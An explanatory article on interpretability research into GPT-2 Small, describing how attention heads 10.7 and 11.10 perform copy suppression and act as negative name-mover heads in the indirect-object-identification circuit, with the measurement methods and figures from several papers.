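# Copy suppression and negative name-mover heads: do some attention heads predict and correct what earlier heads do?

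## How do attention heads shape a model's prediction, and how is that measured?

Attention heads are the components of a language model that carry information from one word of a text to another. Given the words "All's fair in love and", the language model GPT-2 Small predicts "war". Its earlier layers favor "love", which already appears in the text, but an attention head in one of the last layers lowers the score of "love", leaving "war" with the highest score. Researchers call this behavior copy suppression. When that one head is disabled, the model predicts "love" instead of "war".

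A later head may predict where other heads attend and correct for it, or it may only react to what they have already written. Which it does depends largely on what information about one head can reach another, and that depends mostly on how the heads are connected.

### The residual stream

GPT-2 Small is a very small transformer, with 124 million parameters. Transformers are the kind of neural network behind virtually all large language models. The model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of 50,257. At each position in a text, it scores every token in the vocabulary as a candidate for the next token.

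For each position the model keeps a running vector, in GPT-2 Small a list of 768 numbers. The vector starts as an encoding of the token and its place in the text. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call it the residual stream and describe it as a communication channel: it does no processing of its own, and all the layers communicate through it. GPT-2 Small has 12 layers, and each layer consists of 12 attention heads followed by a block of neurons known as an MLP (multilayer perceptron). Every component reads from the stream and adds its own output back in. The final stream at a position is therefore a plain sum,

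$$r = e + \sum_i c_i,$$

where $e$ is the starting vector and the $c_i$ are the outputs of all the heads and MLPs at that position.

Components can only add to the residual stream, so whatever one writes stays there until another writes its negative. In 2021, Elhage and colleagues saw hints of this in some neurons and heads, which seemed to read information from the stream and write it back with the sign reversed. They interpreted this as a kind of memory management.

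Researchers name heads by layer and number, counting both from zero. The head that lowers "love" is 10.7, in the eleventh of the twelve layers.

### What a head does

A head does two separable things. First, its QK circuit (for "query" and "key") determines where it attends. At the current position $i$, the head multiplies the stream by a matrix $W_Q$ to get a query vector, and at each position $j$ up to and including $i$, it multiplies the stream by $W_K$ to get a key vector. The dot product of query and key is the score for position $j$. A softmax then turns the scores into positive attention weights $A_{ij}$ that sum to one over $j$, and these weights are called the head's routing.

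The OV circuit (for "output" and "value") decides what the head writes once it attends somewhere. It amounts to a single matrix, $W_{OV} = W_O W_V$, which the head applies to the vector at the source position. Leaving out bias terms, the head's output at position $i$ is

$$h_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_{OV}\, x_j,$$

with $x_j$ the residual stream at position $j$ as the head reads it.

Because of this split, once the weight on a source position is fixed, the current position has no further effect on what the head writes. Elhage and colleagues found that this causes errors in small models. If a single head raises the odds of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay", it must also raise the odds of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind", because it cannot match the last word to the preposition.

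The same constraint applies to a head that suppresses "love". When the head attends to "love", its OV circuit lowers the model's prediction of "love", more or less regardless of context. Information in GPT-2 flows only forward through the text, so the vector at the earlier position of "love" can't contain information about what the model is about to predict after "and". If the head suppresses "love" only at the right moment, the information about when to do so must come from the query.

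Most heads whose OV circuits researchers can read do the opposite. In a one-layer model that Elhage and colleagues analyzed, 10 of the 12 heads were copying heads, meaning that attention to a token raises that token's own score. They judged this by the eigenvalues of the OV circuit, where a positive eigenvalue corresponds to a set of tokens that raise their own scores. They warned that positive eigenvalues are good evidence of copying but not proof, because a matrix with only positive eigenvalues can still lower the scores of some individual tokens.

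### From the stream to a prediction

After the last layer, the model normalizes the final stream and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix $W_U$, which has one row per vocabulary token. The row for "war" is a direction in the stream, called the unembedding direction of "war", and the further the stream points that way, the higher the score of "war". A softmax turns these scores, the logits, into probabilities. Only differences between logits affect the probabilities. If the logit of "war" is 1 higher than that of "love", "war" is about 2.7 times as likely, whatever the two values are. Researchers therefore often subtract the average logit before comparing runs.

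One can also apply the same final step early, for example to the stream after layer 8, and read off the logits as if the model ended there. This method, introduced in 2020, is called the logit lens. Earlier layers "favor" a word in the sense that this reading gives it a high logit. On GPT-2 models, the guesses in the middle layers are often sensible and tend to settle toward the final answer. But Belrose, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, found that the method fails to give plausible predictions for BLOOM and GPT-Neo. Even where it appears to work, different layers may represent the same feature differently. The logit lens also doesn't show whether a later head reads the stream in the same way, which needs its own experiment.

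The normalization step looks like a technicality and turns out to be a nuisance. GPT-2 uses layer normalization, both before the unembedding and every time a layer reads from the stream:

$$\mathrm{LN}(x) = \frac{x-\mu}{\sigma}\odot\gamma + \beta.$$

Here $\mu$ is the mean of the vector's entries, $\sigma$ is their standard deviation, and $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned constants. As Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, explain, one can fold everything except the division by $\sigma$ into the neighboring weight matrices. The division has to stay. The number $\sigma$ is the normalization factor, and it is proportional to the length of the stream (after subtraction of the mean). With the foldable parts folded in, the logit of a token $t$ is

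$$\text{logit}_t = \frac{1}{\sigma}\Big(w_t \cdot e + \sum_i w_t \cdot c_i\Big) + b_t,$$

where $w_t$ is the token's unembedding direction and $b_t$ a constant. This is nearly a tidy ledger in which each component has its own entry. The trouble is that $\sigma$ depends on all the components together, so removing one of them rescales the entries of all the others.

### Direct effect, total effect and ablation

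A head's effect on a prediction can be measured as a direct effect or a total effect. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) takes its definitions of these from causal inference. The direct effect of changing a head is the change in the logit when every other component keeps its output from the original run. The total effect is the change in the logit when everything downstream recomputes in response. The indirect effect is the part that reaches the logit through other components. A head has a direct effect only if it writes at the position where the model is making its prediction, because a later head must move anything written elsewhere to that position.

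Researchers usually estimate the direct effect of a head with output $h$ on the logit of $t$ as $w_t \cdot h / \sigma$, with $\sigma$ frozen at its value from the normal run. Baroni and colleagues tested this shortcut for every head in GPT-2 Small, using 1,000 text sequences of 512 tokens each. They compared it with an exact calculation, in which they subtracted the head's output from the final stream and normalized again. The two differed by about 49% of the average size of the true effect. In a version of the model fine-tuned to work without the division, the error was zero, because the two calculations are then algebraically identical. An error of 49% doesn't necessarily change which heads rank as most important, but I would not rely on small differences between them.

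Researchers measure a head's total effect by ablating it, which means replacing its output with something uninformative and letting the rest of the model run. The replacement can take three forms.

- Zero ablation puts in a vector of zeros. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, found the results noisy, perhaps because later components rely on a head's average output as a kind of constant background.
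- Mean ablation puts in the head's average output over a set of reference texts. It removes what varies between those texts and keeps what they share. Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with the same grammar and random names, so the replacement could still carry the fact that a name belongs here, without carrying which name.
- Resample ablation puts in the head's output from a run on some other text. The vector is one the head really produces, but a single draw can be unrepresentative, and McGrath and colleagues used 15 alternative prompts to even this out.

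Direct and total effects often differ. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, give the example of a head with a direct effect of 0.5 on the logit of the correct token. After resample ablation, its new direct effect is close to zero, so the logit should fall by 0.5. If it falls by only 0.2, changes elsewhere in the model have made up the other 0.3, which Rushing and Nanda call self-repair. This calculation doesn't show where the 0.3 came from. A later head may have started to promote the token, or a head that had been lowering the token's logit may now lower it less. The normalization factor may also have shrunk, which enlarges every remaining contribution even if no other component's output changes.

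### How one head changes where another attends

An earlier head can influence a later one through the later head's queries, keys or values. The query route matters most for copy suppression. Suppose an earlier head adds a vector $u$ to the stream at position $i$. Setting normalization aside, the later head's query changes from $W_Q x_i$ to $W_Q x_i + W_Q u$, and its score for position $j$ shifts by

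$$(W_Q u)\cdot(W_K x_j).$$

If the shift is positive for some earlier word, the later head attends to that word more; if negative, less.

Wang and colleagues documented a case of this in GPT-2 Small. The model completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", largely because a few late heads, called name-mover heads, attend to "Mary" and copy it. Four earlier heads (7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10) attend mainly to the second "John" and write into the name movers' queries. To isolate this influence, Wang and colleagues used a method they call path patching, which replaces a head's output only along chosen routes. They replaced what the four heads contribute to the name movers' queries with the output those heads produce on sentences with unrelated names. The name movers then attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary". The four heads pass on the identity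 of the repeated name and, to a greater extent, the position where it first occurred.

So one head can redirect another's attention. But the four heads do this without access to the name movers' attention, because the model computes it later and information passes only from earlier layers to later ones.

Attention heads in the same layer cannot read each other's output because they run in parallel. Each head reads the residual stream as it stood when the layer began, and the layer adds all their outputs to the stream together. The name movers in GPT-2 Small are heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0. Head 10.7 can read what 9.6 and 9.9 have written, but it cannot read the output of 10.0, which is in the same layer, at the current position or any earlier one. A head in layer 11 can read the output of all three name movers and of 10.7.

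Even a head in a later layer gets limited information about where an earlier head attended. The earlier head adds only the weighted sum $h_i$ to the residual stream, not its attention weights $A_{ij}$, and that sum is combined with the output of every other component. Different attention patterns can also produce the same sum, for instance when the same word occurs twice in a text and its two source vectors are alike. A later head might still separate the outputs of some earlier heads, since each head writes into a small subspace of the stream and those subspaces need not overlap. But any information it gets about where an earlier head attended must come from that head's output.

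## What are negative name-mover heads?

Negative name-mover heads attend to a name in the text and lower that name's logit. GPT-2 Small has two, heads 10.7 and 11.10. Wang and colleagues found them while studying how the model completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Both heads lower the probability that the model assigns to the right answer, "Mary".

### The task and the score

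The task is called indirect-object identification because the right answer is Mary, the indirect object, who receives the drink, rather than John, the subject, who gives it. Wang and colleagues generated test sentences from 15 templates filled with random names, places and objects, with either name coming first. They scored the model by its logit difference, the logit of the right name minus the logit of the repeated one. The mean over 100,000 sentences was 3.56, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1 in favor of the right name. The right name had the higher logit in 99.3% of the sentences.

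In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) report a much lower success rate for the same model, 79.7% on 300 sentences and between 79.7% and 85.7% over five random draws of sentences. The rate is lower mostly because of the scoring. They let the model write its next few tokens and counted a success only if the first word was the right name, so a continuation such as "the" was a failure even if the model gave "Mary" a much higher probability than "John". Such failures could be common, because the right name had a mean probability of only 49% in Wang and colleagues' data.

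The choice of object also affects the success rate. When John gave "the keys", the model failed on 42 of 45 sentences, perhaps because "the keys to the" is such a common phrase. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi tested a different explanation, an internal feature associated with cryptographic keys, but removing that feature did not help. Without the "keys" sentences, the success rate is about 93%. He, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared the two names' logits in *The price of knowing how a network computes*, and GPT-2 Small and five models of the same design with different random seeds all scored between 98.9% and 99.8%.

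### How the model finds "Mary"

A simple way to solve the task is to collect the names, drop any that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. Wang and colleagues identified a circuit of 26 heads that does roughly this. A circuit is a subset of a model's components that accounts for most of its performance on a task. When every head outside the circuit was mean-ablated, the model kept 87% of its logit difference.

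The process starts at the second "John", where duplicate-token heads, most clearly 0.1 and 3.0, attend to the first "John" and write information about its position. Induction heads get the same information less directly. Earlier heads store at "went" the information that the preceding word was "John". When "John" appears again, an induction head such as 5.5 uses this stored information to attend to "went".

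This information is still in the wrong place, since the model makes its prediction at the final "to". The four heads that steer the name movers bring it there. Wang and colleagues call them S-inhibition heads (S for subject). To compare the two signals that these heads pass on, the repeated name and the position where it first occurred, Wang and colleagues replaced the heads' outputs with outputs from altered sentences. The resulting logit difference was close to

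$$2.31\, s_{\text{pos}} + 0.99\, s_{\text{name}},$$

where each $s$ is 1 if that signal is intact and $-1$ if it points to the other person, and $s_{\text{name}}$ is 0 if the signal carries an unrelated name. With both signals reversed, the model preferred "John" by 3.16, almost as strongly as it had preferred "Mary".

The name movers do the last step. On average they put 0.59 of their attention on the right name, which they then copy.

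Wang and colleagues used this account to build sentences that repeat both names, which should cause errors if the model relies on spotting the repeated name. When they inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" in the middle, the model preferred the wrong name 23% of the time. When the inserted sentence was about John, the rate was 0.4%.

### How path patching exposed the negative heads

Wang and colleagues used path patching, working backward from the logits, to find which heads write the answer. The procedure for one head is as follows.

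1. Run the model on the original sentence and on a second sentence with the same grammar but three unrelated names. Store what every head writes in each run.
2. Run the model on the original sentence again, holding every head at its stored output. The one exception is the head under test, which gets its output from the second sentence. The MLPs and layer normalization recompute as usual.
3. Compare the new logit difference with the normal one, and average over a few hundred pairs of sentences.

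(To test a route that ends at a later head's query, one records the query in the second step and inserts it into a further run, in which everything downstream recomputes.)

Holding the other heads fixed prevents later heads from compensating for the change. The result is nearly the head's direct effect, but it also includes the head's effect through later MLPs, which a strict direct effect would exclude.

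Only a few heads in the last layers made much difference. Replacing the output of heads 9.6, 9.9 or 10.0 sharply lowered the logit difference, which is how Wang and colleagues identified the name movers. Replacing the output of heads 10.7 or 11.10 raised it.

Removing the two heads from the circuit altogether gave the same result. With 10.7 as the only negative head, the circuit's logit difference was 3.13, and with 11.10 as the only one it was 3.27. With neither, it was 4.07, which is higher than the whole model's. Either head on its own therefore lowers the circuit's logit difference by 0.8 to 0.9.

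Negative heads are easy to miss if you judge a circuit only by how closely it matches the whole model's logit difference. Wang and colleagues also tried a smaller circuit with no negative heads and no backup heads (which take over when the name movers are removed). It came within 0.1 of the whole model's logit difference, while the 26-head circuit fell short by 0.46.

A search for the smallest set of heads that carries the answer is no better at finding negative heads. He and colleagues paired sentences that differ only in which name repeats, moved the outputs of chosen heads from one sentence to the other, and checked whether the model's preferred name changed to match. In GPT-2 Small, moving the outputs of three heads was enough to switch the answer in more than 90% of sentence pairs. No smaller set was enough. Moving a negative head's output lowers the model's preference for the name the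 experimenter is trying to make it choose, so the search tends to leave that head out.

### They lower "Mary", not "John"

A rise in the logit difference alone does not show what a head does, since the logit for "Mary" may have gone up or the logit for "John" may have gone down. Wang and colleagues therefore looked at where the negative heads attend and how their weights act on a name. Like the name movers, the negative heads attend mainly to "Mary".

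The copy score tests whether a head's weights copy the names it attends to. The calculation multiplies the residual stream at a name's position, taken after the first MLP layer, by the head's OV matrix and converts the result to logits. This simulates the head attending only to that name. The score is the share of cases in which the name is among the five highest logits, and all three name movers score above 95%. The negative copy score flips the sign of the OV matrix first, so it measures how often the name is among the five tokens whose logits the head lowers most. The negative heads score 98%, compared with 12% for an average head.

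One weakness of this test is that it gives the head an early version of the name, while in the full model the heads read the residual stream after ten or eleven layers. But path patching measures the heads as they normally run, and its results agree with the test's.

The negative heads in this circuit work against the correct name, "Mary", but people (and language models) often assume that they must lower the repeated name, "John". The S-inhibition heads probably add to the confusion because they do work against "John", though mainly by steering the name movers' attention. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a GPT-5 answer that makes this mistake, calling head 10.7 a "subject suppressor" that attends to the subject's name and lowers its logit. The path patching result rules this out, because replacing 10.7's output increases the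 logit difference. If the head mainly lowered "John", it would be helping "Mary", and replacing its output would shrink the difference.

Haklay and colleagues were studying AI agents that run their own experiments to work out what each head does. They included the GPT-5 answer as a sign that the model had memorized the circuit, and their own table lists head 10.7 with the right role. Claude Opus 4.1, the model behind their agents, could also recite much of the circuit without experiments. Its explanations got much worse when more than about 70% of the experimental results were noise, so it was not working from memory alone. Still, if an agent rediscovers these heads today, that is weak evidence that it could have found them without prior knowledge.

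### The hedging conjecture

Negative name-mover heads make a model's correct answers less likely, and Wang and colleagues guessed that this helps the model hedge. Language models are trained to minimize cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. This loss is large when the model is confident and wrong. Suppose a model can give its top token either 90% or 99%, with the remainder going to the only alternative. Choosing 99% lowers the loss by about 0.1 if the top token is correct, but raises it by 2.3 if it is wrong. It therefore lowers the average loss only if the top token is correct more than 96% of the time.

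Wang and colleagues offered this as speculation and did not test it. The guess explains too little, because weaker name movers would also make the model less confident, without separate heads to oppose them. Separate heads make more sense if they push back harder in some contexts than in others, but Wang and colleagues don't say which contexts those would be.

One experiment suggested that the negative heads do something more general than handle names. Wang and colleagues ran the model on sequences of 100 random tokens, with each sequence repeated once so that the next token in the second half could always be predicted from the first half. Most of the name movers and backup heads raised the logit of the correct next token, while the negative heads lowered it.

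### What the circuit leaves unexplained

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they could not explain the attention patterns of the S-inhibition heads or what the MLPs contribute. Removing any one MLP after the first made little difference, but removing all of them at once made the model prefer the wrong name. The researchers also searched for groups of heads whose removal affects the circuit and the whole model differently, which would mean that the circuit is missing something. For the worst group, the two effects differed by 3.09, nearly as much as the model's entire logit difference. Head 10.7 is in three of the four groups they list. A first look at GPT-2 Medium suggested that its behavior is more complicated.

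The circuit has nevertheless become a standard test case. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for finding circuits, checks its algorithms against the known heads and describes the task as the most replicated in the field, although its list of known classes omits the negative heads. *Beyond Patching* (2026) treats the 26 heads as "Ground Truth" for scoring a new method, a stronger claim than Wang and colleagues' own tests support. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) uses the circuit to test a theory of apparent self-repair, on the reasonable grounds that earlier work had already established what each head does.

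Language models in general may not solve the task this way. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) reports a different mechanism in each of three models in the billion-parameter class. In one model, ablating the heads that look like name movers improved performance by 7 percentage points.

The most important gap in the account of the negative heads is what directs their attention. Wang and colleagues traced what influences the name movers' queries but reported no such trace for negative heads 10.7 and 11.10. In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) provided part of that trace for head 11.10. They split each of GPT-2 Small's weight matrices into thousands of simple components, each of which reads one direction and writes another, and followed the Mary and John sentence through them. The same three output components of S-inhibition head 8.6 stood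 out as inputs to the queries of both name mover 9.6 and negative head 11.10. Deleting the query and key components that mattered most in 11.10 changed where it attended. The link from 8.6 is less certain because it rests on a single sentence and a score that ignores layer normalization.

If the link holds, 11.10 could find "Mary" the way a name mover does, from the S-inhibition signal, without using anything the name movers have written. The task is badly suited to testing this, because in Wang and colleagues' standard sentences the name that occurs only once is almost always the one the name movers promote. A head that lowers whatever earlier heads have promoted would therefore look just like a head that lowers whichever name occurs once.

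## How does copy suppression work inside head 10.7?

In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) proposed that copy suppression is head 10.7's main role across all of GPT-2 Small's training text, not only in sentences about Mary and John. Most explanations of model components, including the 26-head circuit, cover only a single narrow task. The peer-reviewed version (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) has the same headline figures.

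### The three steps

In "All's fair in love and", copy suppression goes as follows.

1. Prior copying. By the time the residual stream at "and" reaches layer 10, earlier components have pushed it along the unembedding direction of "love".
2. Attention. Head 10.7 computes its query from that stream. The query matches the key at the earlier position of "love", so the head attends to that position.
3. Suppression. The head's OV circuit turns the vector at "love" into one that points against the unembedding direction of "love", and the head adds it to the stream at "and". The logit of "love" falls and "war" comes out on top.

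Other components do the first step, so head 10.7 only does the second and third. It doesn't need to raise the logit of "war" to make that word more likely. Suppose, for illustration, that the model would otherwise give "love" 50%, "war" 30% and everything else 20%. Lowering the logit of "love" by 1 reduces its probability to about 27%, and "war" rises to about 44% because the probabilities must sum to one.

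### What the head does in ordinary text

McDougall and colleagues ran the model on OpenWebText, an open reconstruction of GPT-2's training data, and mean-ablated the head to see where the loss went up. Ablating its direct effect on the logits raised the average loss by 0.0102, and ablating its effects through later components raised it by 0.0016. Both increases are small compared with the average loss of about 3.03. Without the head's direct effect, the model's typical probability for the right next token would be about 1% lower. Since most of the benefit is direct, an account of what the head writes to the logits can explain most of what it does.

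The benefit is also concentrated. Half of it comes from 5% of the completions. McDougall and colleagues sampled from that 5% and checked each case against three conditions, one for each step:

- a token from the text was among the model's ten likeliest predictions just before the head, according to the logit lens;
- that token was one of the two that the head attended to most;
- it was also one of the ten tokens whose logits the head lowered most.

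All three held in 80% of the sample. For example, after "Millions of Adobe users picked easy-to-guess", the earlier layers favor a second "Adobe", the head suppresses it, and the real text continues with "passwords". After "successfully stopped cocaine and", the head suppresses another "cocaine", and the real text continues with "alcohol". The sample came from the 5% of completions where the head was most useful, so the share could be quite different in the other 95%.

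Neither of these texts has a repeated name for the S-inhibition heads to detect. So a rule such as "lower the name that occurs only once" can't be head 10.7's general procedure, even though it fits the Mary and John sentences.

In *Competition of Mechanisms*, Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024) found the same two negative heads using a different task. They gave GPT-2 Small a false statement followed by the start of the same statement, as in "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". In 96% of 10,000 such prompts, the model gave the false word a higher probability than the true one. Heads 10.7 and 11.10 together supplied about 70% of the attention heads' total contribution against the false word. They did so by attending to the false word and lowering its logit, not by promoting "Apple". Their average reductions, 1.13 and 1.05, were the largest of any heads in the model.

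Ortu and colleagues then multiplied the two heads' attention to the false word by five, and the true word won in about 50% of prompts instead of 4%. But the heads suppress whatever the model is about to repeat, whether or not it is true. *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (Campregher, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this by amplifying the two heads on prompts that contained a true statement. If the heads targeted only falsehoods, this should not have reduced accuracy. Instead, the share of right answers fell steadily, to below 90% at five times the normal attention and below 70% at ten times.

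Campregher and colleagues also found that in 62% of the original prompts, the right answer was already part of the subject's name. At ten times the normal attention, the model gave the right answer in 71% of those prompts. In the remaining prompts, it gave the right answer only 23% of the time and produced neither the true word nor the false one 45% of the time. One would expect this from a head that only removes a candidate, since something else has to supply the replacement. The strength of the effect varied with the kind of answer (a place, a language and so on), but in GPT-2 Small both heads worked against the false word in every category.

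### What the head writes

All of this concerns the head's behavior on particular texts. McDougall and colleagues also read the suppression directly from the weights. They considered an idealized case in which the head attends to a single position and the vector there encodes a single token. The effect on every logit is then a column of the matrix

$$W_U\, W_{OV}\, E,$$

where $E$ has one column for each token in the vocabulary. The result is a table with 50,257 rows and as many columns. The column for "love" lists what happens to each token's logit when the head attends to "love", leaving out the division by the normalization factor. The entry on the diagonal is the effect of attending to "love" on the logit of "love" itself. For a copying head the diagonal entries should be large and positive. For a copy-suppressing head, each should be among the most negative numbers in its column.

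Each column of $E$ is what the first MLP layer produces from one of GPT-2's original token vectors when attention is switched off. McDougall and colleagues call these outputs effective embeddings and use them in place of the original vectors. Later layers of GPT-2 Small seem to identify tokens mainly by these outputs. Deleting the original vectors from the residual stream right after the first MLP layer slightly lowered the loss, from 3.047 to 3.044.

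For 84.70% of the vocabulary, the diagonal entry is among the ten most negative in its column. For 98.86%, it is in the lowest 5%, a much looser standard because 5% of the vocabulary is about 2,500 tokens.

A real source vector contains more than one token's identity, so the idealized case might mislead. To check, McDougall and colleagues collected pairs of positions in OpenWebText where the head gave the earlier position more than 10% of its attention, then computed the direct effect of what the head moved from that position. In 78.24% of these pairs, the attended token was among the ten most suppressed. This is close enough to 84.70% to suggest that the table fairly describes what the head writes in practice.

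Sparse autoencoders provide modest additional evidence that head 10.7 performs copy suppression. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to break a layer's output into a few active "features" out of many thousands. In *Attention SAEs Scale to GPT-2 Small*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) found features in layer 10 that lower the logit of a token in the text and respond to earlier instances of that token. Judging by the autoencoder's weights, head 10.7 contributes most to these features. In the follow-up paper, *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), two raters could explain 80% of a random sample of 30 features from this layer, which suggests that the features are reasonably interpretable. The evidence is modest because the search was shallow, two members of the team had also worked on *Copy Suppression*, and they acknowledged that they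 knew which kinds of feature to expect.

### Which words escape, and which get caught up

The tokens that the head suppresses least are nearly all function words, such as "of", "that", "their", "for", "the", "in" and "to". Their unembedding vectors are shorter than average. Copying them in earlier layers would also do little to improve predictions, because one "of" in a text hardly changes the chance of another, whereas one "Adobe" makes another much more likely.

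The exception for function words is larger than the vocabulary percentages suggest, because these words are a small part of the vocabulary but a large part of English text. The number of tokens that the head doesn't suppress is also unclear. An appendix to the paper gives it as 3,724, which would mean that the head suppresses 92.59% of the vocabulary, not 84.70%. McDougall and colleagues don't explain the difference, though the appendix may use a looser cutoff.

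The head also suppresses tokens that it has not attended to. In 42.00% of pairs, the attended token was among the ten most suppressed, but another token was suppressed most. If that figure and the 78.24% describe the same pairs, as they appear to, the attended token was suppressed most in only about 36%. McDougall and colleagues found that the tokens ranked above it were mostly variants of the same word. They counted a token as a variant if it differed in capitalization, was a plural, had a space in front, shared a root (as in "drive" and "driver"), or came from splitting the word into tokens differently. These rules covered 90% of the cases.

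| Text so far | Head attends to | Head suppresses | Actual next token |
|---|---|---|---|
| America's private prisons … the biggest private | "prisons" | "prison" | "-" |
| SteamVR (formerly known as OpenVR), Valve's alternate | "VR" | "VR" with a space in front | "reality" |
| Berkeley to offer course … university of | "keley" | "Berkeley" | "California" |
| Wrap up the salmon fillets in the foil, carefully | "Wrap" | "wrapping" | "sealing" |

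When "Berkeley" starts a text with no space before it, GPT-2 splits it into "Ber" and "keley". Head 10.7 attends to "keley" and lowers the logit for the complete word, which is a separate token in the vocabulary.

When the head attends to "prisons", it lowers "prison" more than "prisons". The similarity between related words' vectors can't fully explain this. Pushing the residual stream away from "prisons" also pushes it away from "prison", but the average cosine similarity between the attended token and the more suppressed variant was 0.520 (identical directions score 1 and unrelated ones 0). If their unembedding vectors are equally long, a push exactly against "prisons" would therefore lower "prison" only about half as much as "prisons". McDougall and colleagues suggest the name semantic copy suppression for the broader behavior. "Semantic" is too broad, since the rules are mainly about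 spelling and word forms, and none of them would connect "prison" with "jail".

### Where the head attends

The OV circuit accounts for the third step. For the second, McDougall and colleagues built a similar table from the QK circuit. They again took an idealized case, in which the stream at the current position is nothing but the unembedding direction of one token and the source position holds the effective embedding of another. With the query and key matrices combined into $W_{QK} = W_Q^\top W_K$, the attention scores are the entries of

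$$W_U\, W_{QK}\, E.$$

Each row now stands for a predicted token and each column for a token that might occur earlier in the text. The row for "love" gives the score of every possible source token when the model is predicting "love". If the head attends to whatever token the model is predicting, the largest score in that row should be in the "love" column. For 95.72% of the vocabulary, the largest score in a token's row is in that token's own column.

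GPT-2 Small uses the same matrix to encode tokens and to score them, so the vector for "the next token is *love*" resembles the vector for "the current token is *love*". A head could therefore also pass the test by matching similar vectors, without responding to predictions. Duplicate-token heads such as 3.0 do something like this when they attend from the second "John" to the first.

To separate the two possibilities, McDougall and colleagues put effective embeddings on both sides, so that the query represents the token at the current position, not one that the model is predicting. Head 10.7 does much worse on this version, with a median rank of 78 for the matching token, compared with 1 when the query is a predicted token. A matching head should do at least as well. Head 3.0 shows the opposite pattern, with a median rank of 2 when the query is a present token and about 1,900 when it is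 a predicted one. For the name movers, the median rank is 561 or worse on every version of the test.

A rank of 78 out of 50,257 is still high, so 10.7 responds somewhat to plain similarity. But the contrast with 3.0 is hard to explain unless 10.7's query circuit is tuned to what the model predicts.

The idealized key is a rougher approximation. McDougall and colleagues took completions where the head was most useful and, at the most-attended tokens, kept only the part of its key input that lies along the token's effective embedding. The head's attention to those tokens, 0.21 on average, dropped by a median of 0.09. The median drop was 0.06 when they instead used a key computed by running the earlier layers with no access to other words in the text. The head's attention to an earlier "love" therefore seems to depend partly on the words around it. The idealized query has more serious problems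 in real text.

### An ablation that keeps only copy suppression

Each table shows a test of one circuit on artificial inputs. To estimate how much of the head's behavior on real text is copy suppression, McDougall and colleagues deleted everything else the head does and measured how much the model's predictions changed. This procedure, which they call copy-suppression-preserving ablation, restricts both what the head writes and where the information comes from.

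As the head's output is a weighted sum over source positions, one can edit each position's contribution separately. Let $v_j = W_{OV}\,x_j$ be the vector that the head would write if it attended only to position $j$, and let $\hat w_j$ be the unembedding direction of the token at $j$, scaled to length one. The OV restriction replaces the contribution $A_{ij}\,v_j$ with

$$A_{ij}\,\min(0,\ \hat w_j \cdot v_j)\ \hat w_j.$$

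This projects a vector of 768 numbers onto a fixed direction, which gives a single number, and sets that number to zero if it is positive. Only the part that lowers the logit of the attended token remains.

The QK restriction uses the logit lens just before the head to rank the tokens in the text by how strongly the model predicts each one at the current position. It keeps the contributions of the top 5% and replaces all others with their averages. In "All's fair in love and", it keeps the contribution of "love" because the model is predicting "love", and replaces those of "fair" and "in".

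McDougall and colleagues scored the result with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. If $\pi$ is the model's normal distribution over the next token and $\pi'$ is its distribution after an ablation, then

$$D_{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi') = \sum_t \pi_t \log\frac{\pi_t}{\pi'_t},$$

which is zero when the two are identical. They averaged this over OpenWebText for their own ablation, giving $\bar D_{CSPA}$, and for mean ablation of the head's entire direct effect, giving $\bar D_{MA}$. The share of the effect explained is

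$$1 - \frac{\bar D_{CSPA}}{\bar D_{MA}}.$$

A score of 100% would mean that deleting parts of the head did not change the predictions, and 0% would mean that it changed them as much as removing the head's whole direct effect.

The score was 76.9% with both restrictions, 81.1% with only the OV restriction, and 95.2% with only the QK restriction. In the 1% of completions where removing the head changes the predictions most, the score with both restrictions was 88.1%.

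Restricting the OV circuit lowers the score by 18.9 percentage points, restricting the QK circuit lowers it by 4.8, and restricting both lowers it by 23.1. Most of the unexplained effect is therefore in what the head writes. Some of that is probably semantic copy suppression. When the head attends to "prisons" and lowers the prediction of "prison", the OV restriction keeps only the reduction for "prisons", so "prison" falls by less than it should. Counting related forms as copy suppression, which seems fair, would probably raise the score. The small QK loss shows that nearly all of the head's direct effect comes from attending to tokens that the model was already predicting more strongly than others in the text.

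### How much the 76.9% means

The score depends heavily on the measure. McDougall and colleagues repeated the calculation with the loss in place of the KL divergence. Their ablation recovered 82% when measured by the average change in loss, where increases and decreases cancel, but only 45% when measured by the average absolute change.

The absolute measure is demanding because the head does harm nearly as often as it does good. Suppressing a word raises the loss when the model is right to repeat it, and many of the head's gains and losses offset each other, leaving a small average benefit. Most heads in layers 9 to 11 also have a harmful direct effect on more than a quarter of completions. McDougall and colleagues attribute the low figure mainly to the many completions where the head matters little. In the 1% of completions with the largest changes in loss, the absolute measure recovered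 73.3%.

If the head moves the logit of a correct token that has a very low probability, the loss changes but the KL divergence hardly does, because it weights each token by its original probability. The ablation also discards these effects by design, since it keeps only contributions from tokens that the model already favors, so KL divergence understates the resulting error.

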